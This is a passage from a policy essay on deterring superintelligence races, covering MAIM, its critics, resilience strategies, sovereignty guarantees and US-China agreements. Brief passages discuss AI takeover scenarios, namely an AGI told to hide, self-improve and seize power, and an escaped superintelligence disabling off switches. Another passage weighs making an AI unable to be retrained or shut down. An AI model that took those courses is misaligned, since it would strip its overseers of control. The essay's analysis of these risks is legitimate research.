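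The proposal includes a series of increasingly severe responses. The mildest is espionage, which rivals would carry out anyway. The next are covert sabotage that spoils a training run, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts with a milder response gives its rival a chance to back down, and may not need to escalate.

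Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this standoff would arise by itself but need upkeep. They want governments to tell each other what they would treat as a threat and how they would respond. Companies would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Neither side would protect its AI projects so heavily that the other saw it as a drastic escalation. Inspections would eventually let each side check on the other without relying only on spies. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the most basic version of MAIM requires no treaty, but that the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

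*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes MAIM alongside nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, who have no giant data centres to threaten. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the United States so that it does not fall behind while deterrence holds.

These aims sometimes conflict. Nonproliferation calls for tight security at AI companies, whereas MAIM works only if Chinese spies and hackers can get in. A company could in theory keep out criminals but not the best state hackers. Policy researcher Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* similarly suggests that American companies should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity if MAIM is to succeed. Competitiveness creates a different problem, since the United States would have to stay strong in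 AI without China concluding that it was seeking dominance.

### What a deterrent needs

Deterrence makes an action less attractive by attaching a penalty to it. David Abecassis sets out the conditions for this in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Both sides must recognise a line that the deterred state must not cross, and the deterring state must be able to see when someone crosses it. The threat must be credible, which requires both the means and the will to carry it out, and the penalty must outweigh what the other side would gain.

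Deterrence also needs assurance. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes you won't shoot once they stop.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A line both sides recognise | A nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research, which may arrive by degrees |
| Seeing the line crossed | Sensors detect missiles in flight | Spies have to judge what the software in a data centre can do |
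| A credible threat | Enough weapons survive an attack to strike back | Sabotage has to succeed, and the saboteur has to risk retaliation |
| Assurance | A state that does not attack avoids retaliation and keeps its own weapons | A state that holds back has to trust that its rivals are holding back too |

MAIM depends on assurance more than nuclear deterrence does, though its critics have written less about assurance than about the other conditions. A country that stops short of superintelligence may have no protection if its rival carries on in secret, whereas a nuclear power that refrains from attacking still has its own weapons.

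The leading country would also have to convince others that it did not intend to use its lead against them. They fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling", in which the United States uses a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. Delaney doubts that an American promise would bind the United States once it had the advantage, because no other country could enforce it. He raises the idea of the United States writing into its AI systems' specifications that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any successor without that rule, but he suspects that Washington would be reluctant to accept such strict limits.

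Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop its rival from acquiring a capability (deterrence by denial), whereas a nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens (deterrence by punishment). Hendrycks and Khoja therefore compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call this preemption, though an attack on a project still months from completion would usually be called preventive.

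A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show how much denial demands. It concerns a state that is considering a nuclear first strike. Let *V* be the value of winning, π the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of making the attempt. The attacker is indifferent between striking and waiting when π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0. Striking therefore pays only if *V* is greater than

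*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

The more damage retaliation would do, the higher this threshold. It also rises steeply as the chance of success falls towards zero.

The same formula can describe a bid for superintelligence if π is the chance that the project survives sabotage. Suppose the attempt costs 1 and has an even chance of success. The prize would have to be worth more than 1,002 to justify the attempt if failure brought nuclear retaliation that did 1,000 units of damage, but only more than 2 if failure just meant losing the project (*D* = 0). Sabotage would have to succeed 999 times out of 1,000 to raise the threshold to 1,000 by denial alone. The example is illustrative, but it shows why so much of the debate is about how well sabotage would work.

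*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is even more pessimistic. A state that waits in a nuclear standoff survives, but in the paper's model of the race to AGI, it is either dominated by the winner or, if the winner loses control, caught in the catastrophe. Either way, it can't retaliate afterwards. The model relies on the strong assumption that AGI brings absolute dominance, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume something similar about superintelligence, which is why they want states to make their threats before anyone has it.

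### Unclear lines and late detection

Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this is about the last moment anyone could react. Hendrycks expects such a recursion to take months, but if it took days or weeks, other countries might not notice until it was over. A developer could also approach the line gradually by handing a little more of its research to AI each month, a tactic strategists call salami slicing, and no single month would give a rival clear grounds for an attack.

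Events since 2025 support Abecassis on this point. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress, the automation of AI research is well under way, yet it is hard to say when Beijing should have objected.

Drawing the line earlier is difficult too. A model that gets better at programming also tends to get better at AI research, so governments can't easily forbid one and allow the other. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve a model after training it. A foreign government would have to judge all this with less information than the developers have.

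In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold examines what governments could see of foreign AI projects. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but they can mislead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model it had developed for much less than leading American models cost, partly through better algorithms. Counting China's chips would have given little warning. Washington might also wrongly interpret a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud-computing service as a rush to build superintelligence.

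Arnold thinks China can spy on American AI progress more easily than the United States can spy on China's, because American companies are careless about security and China's political system makes foreign spying hard. If so, MAIM would be lopsided, since China would know roughly when to act while the United States would more often be guessing. Spying could also cause trouble, because an agent who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably steal the research too.

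Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see, and it can't see them without the inspections it is using the threat to get. It could instead threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centres or assets unconnected with AI, but that would look like blackmail and its rival would have good reason to resist.

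Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Governments could start with vague lines and clarify them in talks. If talks failed, a small act of sabotage would show the other side that it had gone too far.

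This answers part of the objection, since a threat can deter without a precise threshold, as the American one seems to. But governments might disagree about whether a recursion had happened at all, whereas everyone would know that a national blackout had happened, even if they disagreed about how to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful.

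The two sides are closer than they look on where to draw the line. Abecassis would draw it much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, better transparency could support earlier lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis admits that an early line would delay some of AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

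### Would sabotage work, and would anyone try it?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who worked together at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubt both. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they point out that the owner of a damaged data centre can rebuild it or move the work elsewhere. Advances in distributed computing may make AI projects less dependent on particular buildings. A determined government could also put its data centres underground.

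Abecassis adds that developers watch their training runs closely and keep earlier versions, so they might lose only some progress if someone tampered with a run. He cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, which is famous as a success but probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides kept advancing, but more slowly. He has not yet seen a game in which sabotage stopped AI development.

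Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI development is centralised and vulnerable today, and that changing this would set a state back considerably. A company that spends money and time on hardening its data centres has less of both for research. Delaney's later review adds that a rival could tamper with American AI systems, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to trust those systems with military tasks, which would reduce the advantage it gains from superintelligence.

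Whether delay is enough depends on the size of the lead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in early 2025. If the gap is still about that size, sabotage that delayed the leader by six months would erase its lead, even if it could rebuild everything it lost. If the leader were two years ahead, or in the middle of a fast recursion, the same delay might achieve little. Sabotage is therefore better suited to keeping two close rivals level than to stopping either of them from eventually building superintelligence. Theft can also narrow the gap between the two countries, with less violence. One reply posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, defending MAIM, counts stealing a rival's model as a kind of maiming attack for this reason.

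Wildeford and Delaney also compare MAIM with MAD point by point and conclude that it falls short. For example, a country usually knows who fired a missile at it, but it might never learn who sabotaged its data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja say this holds MAIM to the wrong standard, because MAD depends on retaliation and so requires each side to know whom to hit. Under MAIM, a state acts before the danger arrives, and the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project whoever the saboteur might be.

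Sabotage can block a rival's AI project even if the rival never learns who was responsible, but the proposed ladder of responses depends on attribution. If Beijing uses a small attack to warn Washington that it is alarmed, Washington has to know that Beijing was behind it. Washington could mistake anonymous sabotage for a criminal attack or a technical fault.

Governments may also lack the will to attack. Wildeford and Delaney write that governments regard training an AI as normal but firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. To attack, China's leaders would have to be very confident that American AI was about to give the United States dominance, and they might not be. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that shares this doubt could miss the danger altogether.

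Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp the stakes, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. The norm against attacking data centres has already weakened. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. According to an analysis from Georgia Tech, this was the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. A drone that landed near a third Amazon facility, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to Fortune (2026). Kahn (2026) reported that all three went offline, which disrupted banking and payments in the region.

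Iran's strikes confirm that data centres are easy to hit and make it harder to call such attacks unthinkable. But Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel, and its targets were in Gulf states without nuclear weapons, whereas China would be attacking a nuclear power in peacetime. The strikes also interrupted commercial services, a much smaller effect than stopping a superintelligence project.

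Fear of retaliation is the best reason to expect China to refrain from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague red lines can deter. But if that threat deters China from attacking the power grid, it may also deter China from attacking a data centre, which MAIM requires China to be willing to do.

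Washington could make that threat explicit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of American AI, and calls the lack of one a significant gap in current policy. The government would commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, in a detailed and largely classified policy, and issue a vaguer public statement. The idea is older than MAIM. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. Such threats would protect a bid for dominance as well as ordinary AI services. The reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts that a state could undermine MAIM by threatening all-out retaliation, and calls this plausible but destabilising.

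### Escalation

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made the broadest criticism of MAIM in a 2025 essay, and Mazarr returned to it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* after Hendrycks and Khoja replied. The RAND critics argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's AI would seldom be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Because neither side would know when the critical moment had come, each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

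They also doubt that the threat would change anyone's behaviour. A government that gives in loses its AI programme, so it is no worse off if it carries on and the programme is destroyed in an attack, and it may succeed. If it reaches superintelligence before the attack, it may even be able to prevent it, so the threat could encourage the government to hurry.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would threaten only especially dangerous methods, above all a recursion. A government could therefore back down and still have advanced AI, developed in safer ways. If it pressed on despite small attacks and requests for talks, its rivals would at least have learned something about its intentions.

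Hendrycks and Khoja say the RAND critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. Governments would fear a rival's project and misjudge its progress with or without a theory of deterrence. A country with weak AI, such as Russia, might go straight to war if it saw no other way to stop its rivals. They argue that an agreed ladder of responses makes this situation somewhat safer. Rendall and colleagues lend some support to the claim that superintelligence itself creates these dangers, since they think even unjustified fears of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

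MAIM would not necessarily reduce the danger. A government that adopts it prepares its attacks in advance and keeps its own projects exposed, and both could make a crisis worse. Mazarr argues in a later essay that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be able to carry out a successful first strike on the other's AI.

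Mazarr's comparison only partly holds. An attack on a data centre would leave the victim's nuclear weapons intact, so the victim would not have to choose between using them and losing them. This is less reassuring the more armed forces depend on AI. Delaney warns that an attack on AI infrastructure could look more aggressive than the attacker intended, because the same infrastructure supports the economy and the military.

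Later events also weaken Hendrycks and Khoja's Iranian example. In September 2025, they cited American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme as a model of preemption. By the following March, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. One case proves little, and the war may have had several causes, but it casts doubt on the idea that sabotage can stay limited, even against a country that has no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

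### Prediction and advice

Some of the disagreement arises because MAIM is both a prediction about what states will do and advice about what they should do. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, by MAIM's originators, predicts that MAIM "will become the default regime" and also tells the United States what to threaten. The reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article admits that the original paper could have been clearer about the distinction. It describes the prediction as a claim that states can cripple each other's AI projects and have reason to do so. The advice is to keep things that way, for example by concentrating compute where others can see it, even when technology makes it easier to hide.

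Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will act to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, and the result is sensitive to modest changes in them. Putting each step at 80% would give 51%, while 50% would give 12.5%. Read literally, Delaney's second step also leaves out the outcome that MAIM's supporters want most, in which the United States holds back because of the threat and China never has to attack.

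The prediction has two parts, and the evidence for them differs. One is that states will sabotage threatening AI projects. Players in Abecassis's war games often did so, and covert cyberattacks are already a normal part of rivalry between states. Sabotage might not halt a project, but that hardly weakens this part of the prediction, because a government may think a few months' delay is worthwhile. Fear of nuclear retaliation would deter open strikes much more than covert attacks.

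The other part of the MAIM argument is that the threat of sabotage will persuade states not to try for superintelligence. The objections about unclear lines and unreliable sabotage are much stronger against this part. A government can't avoid crossing a line that it doesn't know about, and it may accept some delay from sabotage if the prize is big enough. The two countries therefore seem more likely to keep racing while sabotaging each other's projects than to settle into the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. Mazarr reports that so far neither government seems to see a decisive moment approaching, which suggests that the mutual understanding MAIM needs does not yet exist.

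RAND's warning about a hair trigger is an objection to the advice. It does little to weaken the prediction, because states have drifted into dangerous standoffs before. The United States could accept that China may attack its data centres and still refuse to make an attack easier.

Whether the United States should refuse to accept MAIM depends partly on values. Delaney compares three futures: MAIM leads to nuclear war, MAIM leads to a joint slowdown, or the United States reaches superintelligence alone. Someone who thinks researchers are unlikely to make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one. Someone who thinks the safety problem is manageable, or who dreads a future that China helps to shape, may prefer to protect American projects and threaten retaliation. Both groups can support research on AI safety and verification methods.

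The strongest argument for the policies MAIM's supporters recommend is that an unrestrained race would be worse, but those are not the only two options. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make their own projects hard to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, and proposes that the United States invest in the kind of protection that MAIM's supporters ask it to limit.

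## Balance of power through parity, restraint and resilience

Two countries could maintain a balance of power even if neither could wreck the other's data centres. They could stay roughly level in AI, promise to leave each other's projects alone, or become so hard to hurt that an attack would achieve little. Michael Mazarr of RAND combines these ideas in an alternative to MAIM that he calls Resilient Equilibrium.

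### Mazarr's alternative to threats

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps. An AI might far outdo people in some fields but make slow progress in biology, because living systems are too complicated for intelligence alone to bring quick results. Even major discoveries can take years to test and manufacture. On this view, there will be no single moment when one country becomes able to impose its will on the rest, and so no last chance for the others to stop it by force.

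Under Mazarr's plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that looked like an attempt to subjugate others. Mazarr admits promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. He would support the promises with greater openness and joint work on dangers both countries fear, such as terrorists using AI to design biological weapons. Good intelligence about Chinese AI would make Washington less likely to panic, and steady investment would keep the United States from falling so far behind that it became desperate.

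Resilience is the most important part of this strategy. The United States would hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, and keep enough spare capacity to survive an attack. It would also strengthen its cybersecurity and prepare essential services to keep working when damaged. Mazarr compares this to the secure second strike that kept the nuclear peace, because an attacker would have to expect retaliation.

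He prefers this to threats partly because he thinks the worst dangers may not come from the other superpower. A terrorist could release an engineered pathogen, or an AI system could cause serious harm without anyone intending it, and bombing a rival's data centres would not prevent either. Mazarr predicted that incidents of this general kind might begin within months, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits his prediction well. American agents attacked an American company, so a threat from Beijing would probably not have prevented it.

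Mazarr's forecast of gradual progress is easier to doubt. If AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, as METR estimates, a modest lead could grow quickly. Mazarr concedes that his argument would change if AI development had a single profound threshold. In that case, China might regard hardened American data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance. A promise not to attack would also be hardest to keep at that point, when it would matter most.

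The AGI Rideout strategy proposed by Frelinger and Mueller depends less on a particular forecast, because they want the United States to put avoiding disaster first whatever course AI takes. The country would protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a more self-interested reason for resilience. He describes AI competition as a marathon in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that copes well with accidents would gain an advantage even if it were never attacked, so it can start preparing without waiting for its rival to agree.

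*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to examine whether the United States and China would show restraint. In the simplest model, they play a prisoner's dilemma once. Their economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option of a preemptive strike makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control.

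Resilience may matter more than a promise of restraint. Suppose sabotage has a probability *q* of working, would be worth *g* to the attacker if it worked, and would lead the attacker to lose *c* on average, mostly through retaliation. The attacker expects to gain if *qg* is greater than *c*. If *g* is 10 and *c* is 3, a state can expect to gain from sabotage that works half the time, but not from sabotage that works one time in five. Hardening data centres lowers *q*, and the ability to hit back raises *c*. A promise changes the calculation only if breaking it would harm the state that made it.

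### What should the leader promise?

Even with a promise not to attack data centres, a country that is behind in AI would not know what will happen to it once its rival has much better AI. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish two assurances that the leading country could offer. In a balance-of-power guarantee, it promises that AI will not shift relative power much. In a sovereignty guarantee, it promises that AI will not threaten other states' independence, and in particular their nuclear deterrents, even if power does shift. The hardware in the paper's title is a secure processor attached to AI chips, which could prove how owners use the chips or enforce agreed rules.

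There are several ways to keep power roughly level, and each has a weakness.

| Way to preserve the balance | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Cap the size of models or the computing used to train them | Better algorithms get more out of the same inputs |
| Cap each country's total data-centre compute | Algorithms can still improve |
| Cap what AI systems can do, as measured by tests | Developers could cheat on the tests, and a country with more chips could still run more copies |
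| Share the leading models | Automatic enforcement probably needs a trusted third party |
| Let each bloc veto the other's AI development | A veto on particular training runs is hard to build, while a simpler one would switch off much of a country's compute |
| Develop frontier AI in one international project | Governments would have to give up their own projects |
| Limit the size of armed forces | Economies and technology could still drift far apart |

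A sovereignty guarantee requires the leader to give up less. The leader could promise not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear weapons, such as a highly effective missile defence. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on missile defence in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The leader could also promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons for attack, which would help protect countries without a nuclear deterrent.

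If AI made the American economy ten times the size of China's within a decade, the balance of power would be gone, and any guarantee to preserve it would have failed. But if the United States had kept its promise not to build a near-perfect missile shield or a way to destroy every Chinese submarine, China could still retaliate against American cities. Washington could not safely invade China or overthrow its government, so the guarantee of China's sovereignty would have held.

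North Korea is an example of a weak state that deters much stronger ones. Its population is less than half of South Korea's and 7% of the United States', and its economy is tiny. James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, argues that its nuclear weapons nevertheless make it quite secure against invasion. They have also helped it resist American pressure to change its behaviour.

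Countries that are ahead in AI would much rather offer a sovereignty guarantee, because they could keep most of the benefits of their lead. Countries that are behind have reason to hold out for a balance-of-power guarantee while they still have something to bargain with. AI might later produce a weapon that nobody thought to ban, and by then the weaker country would have little influence over how the stronger country used it. Checking that nobody was developing such a weapon could mean monitoring a country's entire research system.

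Aarne and Petrie also consider whether two blocs would stick to an agreement that preserved the balance. In a simplified version of their model, keeping the balance is worth 1, while losing a race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let *W* be the value of winning, *p* the chance that the first side to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe, and *c* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. Cheating is then worth

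(1 − *c*)*pW*.

If *W* is 1.5 and *p* is 75%, cheating is worthwhile only when *c* is below about 11%, close to the 10% that Aarne and Petrie give. The threshold would be lower if governments considered catastrophe worse than defeat. But if a government valued victory at three times the existing balance, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed about 56% to deter it. As in Root's model, shared danger makes restraint more attractive, but it may not be enough to restrain a government that badly wants to dominate.

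### A balance with more than two powers

An agreement between the United States and China could leave every other country dependent on them. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) would give more states the power to stop dangerous AI projects. Under this strategy, a new international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier compute in a few closely monitored sites and develop safe advanced AI there. The organisation's early structure would resemble the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled the heavy industries of France, West Germany and four other countries after the Second World War.

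The organisation could cut off members that broke the rules, first from its best models and eventually from compute. Members would also have remote off switches, which a minority of perhaps 30% could activate together. If 20 countries belonged, six could stop a project that the other 14 wanted to protect. As the situation became safer, members would regain control of more compute, with shares that better reflected population and need.

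MSADS extends MAIM and keeps sabotage as a last resort. If the organisation fell under one country's control, or a member defected and disabled its off switches, another state could bomb the data centres, which would be far from cities. France and Britain could start the scheme with other willing countries and publicly warn others about AI development that would threaten them. Those warnings would be hard to believe, because France would have to be willing to attack data centres belonging to a nuclear-armed ally. The United States would also have to hand over most of its advantage in compute before the off switches could cover its main projects.

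Middle powers, states that can't lead in frontier AI but have other leverage, have less drastic options. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have companies that make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Other countries can offer electricity and sites for data centres, investment in AI companies, or diplomatic support. In an interview with Tom Reed, the AI policy analyst Anton Leicht favours an arrangement in which the United States builds the leading models and its allies supply parts, manufacturing and data centres in return for access to the models. If that failed, he thinks the only real hedge would be an allied frontier project costing about $500 billion.

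Forethought, a research organisation, recommends a tougher version of this bargain. American companies would have to sell middle powers access on equal terms, and if Washington blocked this, middle powers should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. They could also demand kill switches on American data centres, in case the United States stopped honouring the deal once it had superintelligence. Their bargaining power will shrink as the United States pulls ahead and needs its allies less.

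Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes specialising in one part of the supply chain among its options. But withholding supplies encourages customers to replace them. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, prompting South Korea to build up its own suppliers. Threatening to stop selling may therefore be more useful than stopping.

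Middle powers have also struggled to bargain as a group. According to Brookings, 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, have joined Pax Silica, an American-led framework for cooperation on chips, minerals and energy. The EU joined in June 2026 after France initially opposed it. Brookings notes that these countries have not built a complementary framework of their own, so they still tend to follow Washington's lead.

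If bargaining failed, Forethought would try to build a sovereignty guarantee into the AI. Even if the United States produced 99% of the world's output, its superintelligence would refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their independence. People elsewhere could be rich and free even though their countries had become economically insignificant. But the guarantee would be binding only if Americans could not retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it. They would have to give the AI permanent power over their own government and armed forces, which is a lot to ask of them to reassure countries such as Britain.

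### Would equals be more likely to fight?

Power transition theory suggests that countries are most likely to fight when a challenger approaches equality with the leader. AI could increase this risk because its power is hard to measure. Even if the two countries were exactly equal, their governments might not know it. Rendall and colleagues warn that two sides might go to war because each believed it had a good chance of winning.

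Nuclear weapons make small changes in AI capability matter less, because a government that knows it can destroy several of its rival's cities doesn't need to know whose AI is slightly better. Fearon compares a conflict between countries without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

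This makes conquest unlikely but doesn't rule out war. Fearon includes Taiwan among the disputes that could lead nuclear powers to take such risks. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race gives both sides another reason to care about it. Parity would do little to settle a dispute over something both governments badly want.

Supporters of a balance can also argue that lasting parity is safer than a rapid shift in power, and that caps or shared models could keep two countries level for years. But a cap that allowed China to catch up would cause the transition that Organski feared. American officials would need to believe that the cap would also stop China from overtaking them.

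### Several developers or one?

A balance between states may also leave several of them developing dangerous AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that as more actors become able to do frontier research, loss of control becomes more likely and a coordinated pause becomes harder to arrange. If each of *n* projects independently has a probability *r* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

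1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each project independently carries a 5% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 23% with five projects and 40% with ten. These numbers are illustrative, and real risks would not be independent, since developers copy each other's methods and mistakes.

Reliable control over each AI would not remove the danger of a takeover. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world in which more and more people have obedient AGIs that can improve themselves. Sooner or later, someone might tell theirs to hide, improve itself and take over. A balance of power between a few cautious governments could prevent this only if they also kept the technology from spreading.

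The risk from each project also depends on how its developers behave. Two projects that had time for safety work and carried a 2% risk each would together be safer than one rushed project with a 5% risk. A balance of power that slowed everyone down could therefore reduce the danger even with more developers, but one that left two equals racing would not. Forethought sees real advantages in having several strong powers, but accepts that this could lead to more racing and war, and make weapons that favour attackers harder to contain.

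A single winner would also be dangerous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that any group controlling a superintelligence could escape political checks and overthrow existing authorities in a "snap coup". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if AGI gave its owner a decisive advantage, one person who gained control of it could dominate the world. Even a well-meaning victor might permanently impose its values on everyone. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that concentrating so much power in one organisation would encourage a ruthless struggle to lead it.

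If power stayed divided among several countries, a coup in one would not automatically spread to the others, and their governments could still resist. This is the best argument for accepting some of the extra risk that comes with having several powers. It is much stronger for someone who worries mainly about what people will do with superintelligence than for someone who expects the first uncontrolled system to kill everyone, since having several governments would not protect against that.

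States could also divide power without each building its own frontier AI. In a joint project like the one in MSADS, several governments could control off switches while a single team did the most dangerous research. That would leave fewer places where an accident could begin and give outsiders a way to stop a team that tried to seize power. But the arrangement would depend on the off switches working, and a superintelligence that had escaped the team's control would have a strong incentive to disable them.

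## Cooperation: proposed agreements and talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of AI accidents. These are modest commitments, and the two countries are nowhere near sharing off switches. Researchers have proposed agreements that go much further. The table starts with those that would require the least of governments.

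| Kind of agreement | What governments would have to do | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Warn each other about serious AI accidents | War through misunderstanding |
| Shared testing standards | Make developers test models in agreed ways | Loss of control |
| Limits on dangerous uses | Keep certain decisions or weapons out of AI's hands | War |
| Caps on training | Forbid or supervise training above an agreed size | Loss of control, and domination if the cap binds everyone |
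| Joint development | Move the most advanced work into a shared organisation | Domination, at least among the members |
| Halt to superintelligence | Stop work towards it and admit inspectors | Loss of control and domination |

### Hotlines, tests and limits on use

The Cold War provides a good model for an incident hotline. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union added an agreement on nuclear accidents to the hotline they had set up in 1963. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and raise the risk of war, and to announce tests of missiles that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other.

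An agreement on AI incidents would need triggers that are just as specific, such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's power grid without orders. The country receiving the warning would also have to believe it, even though a government that had ordered the break-in would have reason to call it an accident too.

Shared testing standards would require more of governments, which would have to impose them on their own companies. In September 2024, scientists from China, the United States and other countries met in Venice as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. They proposed requiring developers to make a strong case that a model was safe before deploying it, once its capabilities passed agreed thresholds. A company that delays a release for testing loses less if its foreign competitors have to run the same tests.

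Officials cannot agree on a threshold for a danger they define differently, and unofficial talks have made some progress on these definitions. *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a meeting in Dubai where more than 30 Chinese and American participants worked on sorting AI risks into tiers and clarifying what each side means by "loss of control".

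In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the best-known limit on a dangerous use of AI. It is easier to keep than most because neither government wants faulty software to launch its own missiles, whatever the other does. But it covers only the final decision. If an AI system interprets the radar data and recommends a launch, a president with a few minutes to decide may do little more than approve it.

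None of these measures limits how capable AI becomes. In 2025, Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a treaty that would begin to do so. It would require strict oversight of developers training a model with more than an agreed amount of compute. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit the model and the developer's security and management, and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

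### An AI cartel

The United States and China might find it easier to restrict other countries than themselves. The RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection with Kreps's and Brundage's papers also discusses an "AI cartel", in which the leading AI powers remain rivals but cooperate to stop the most dangerous capabilities from spreading.

Rivals have cooperated before to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the superpowers worked together to keep others from getting the bomb. Washington and Moscow submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, during the Vietnam War. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, they and other suppliers agreed on common rules for nuclear exports. The treaty did not stop every country that wanted a bomb, but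 only nine have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s.

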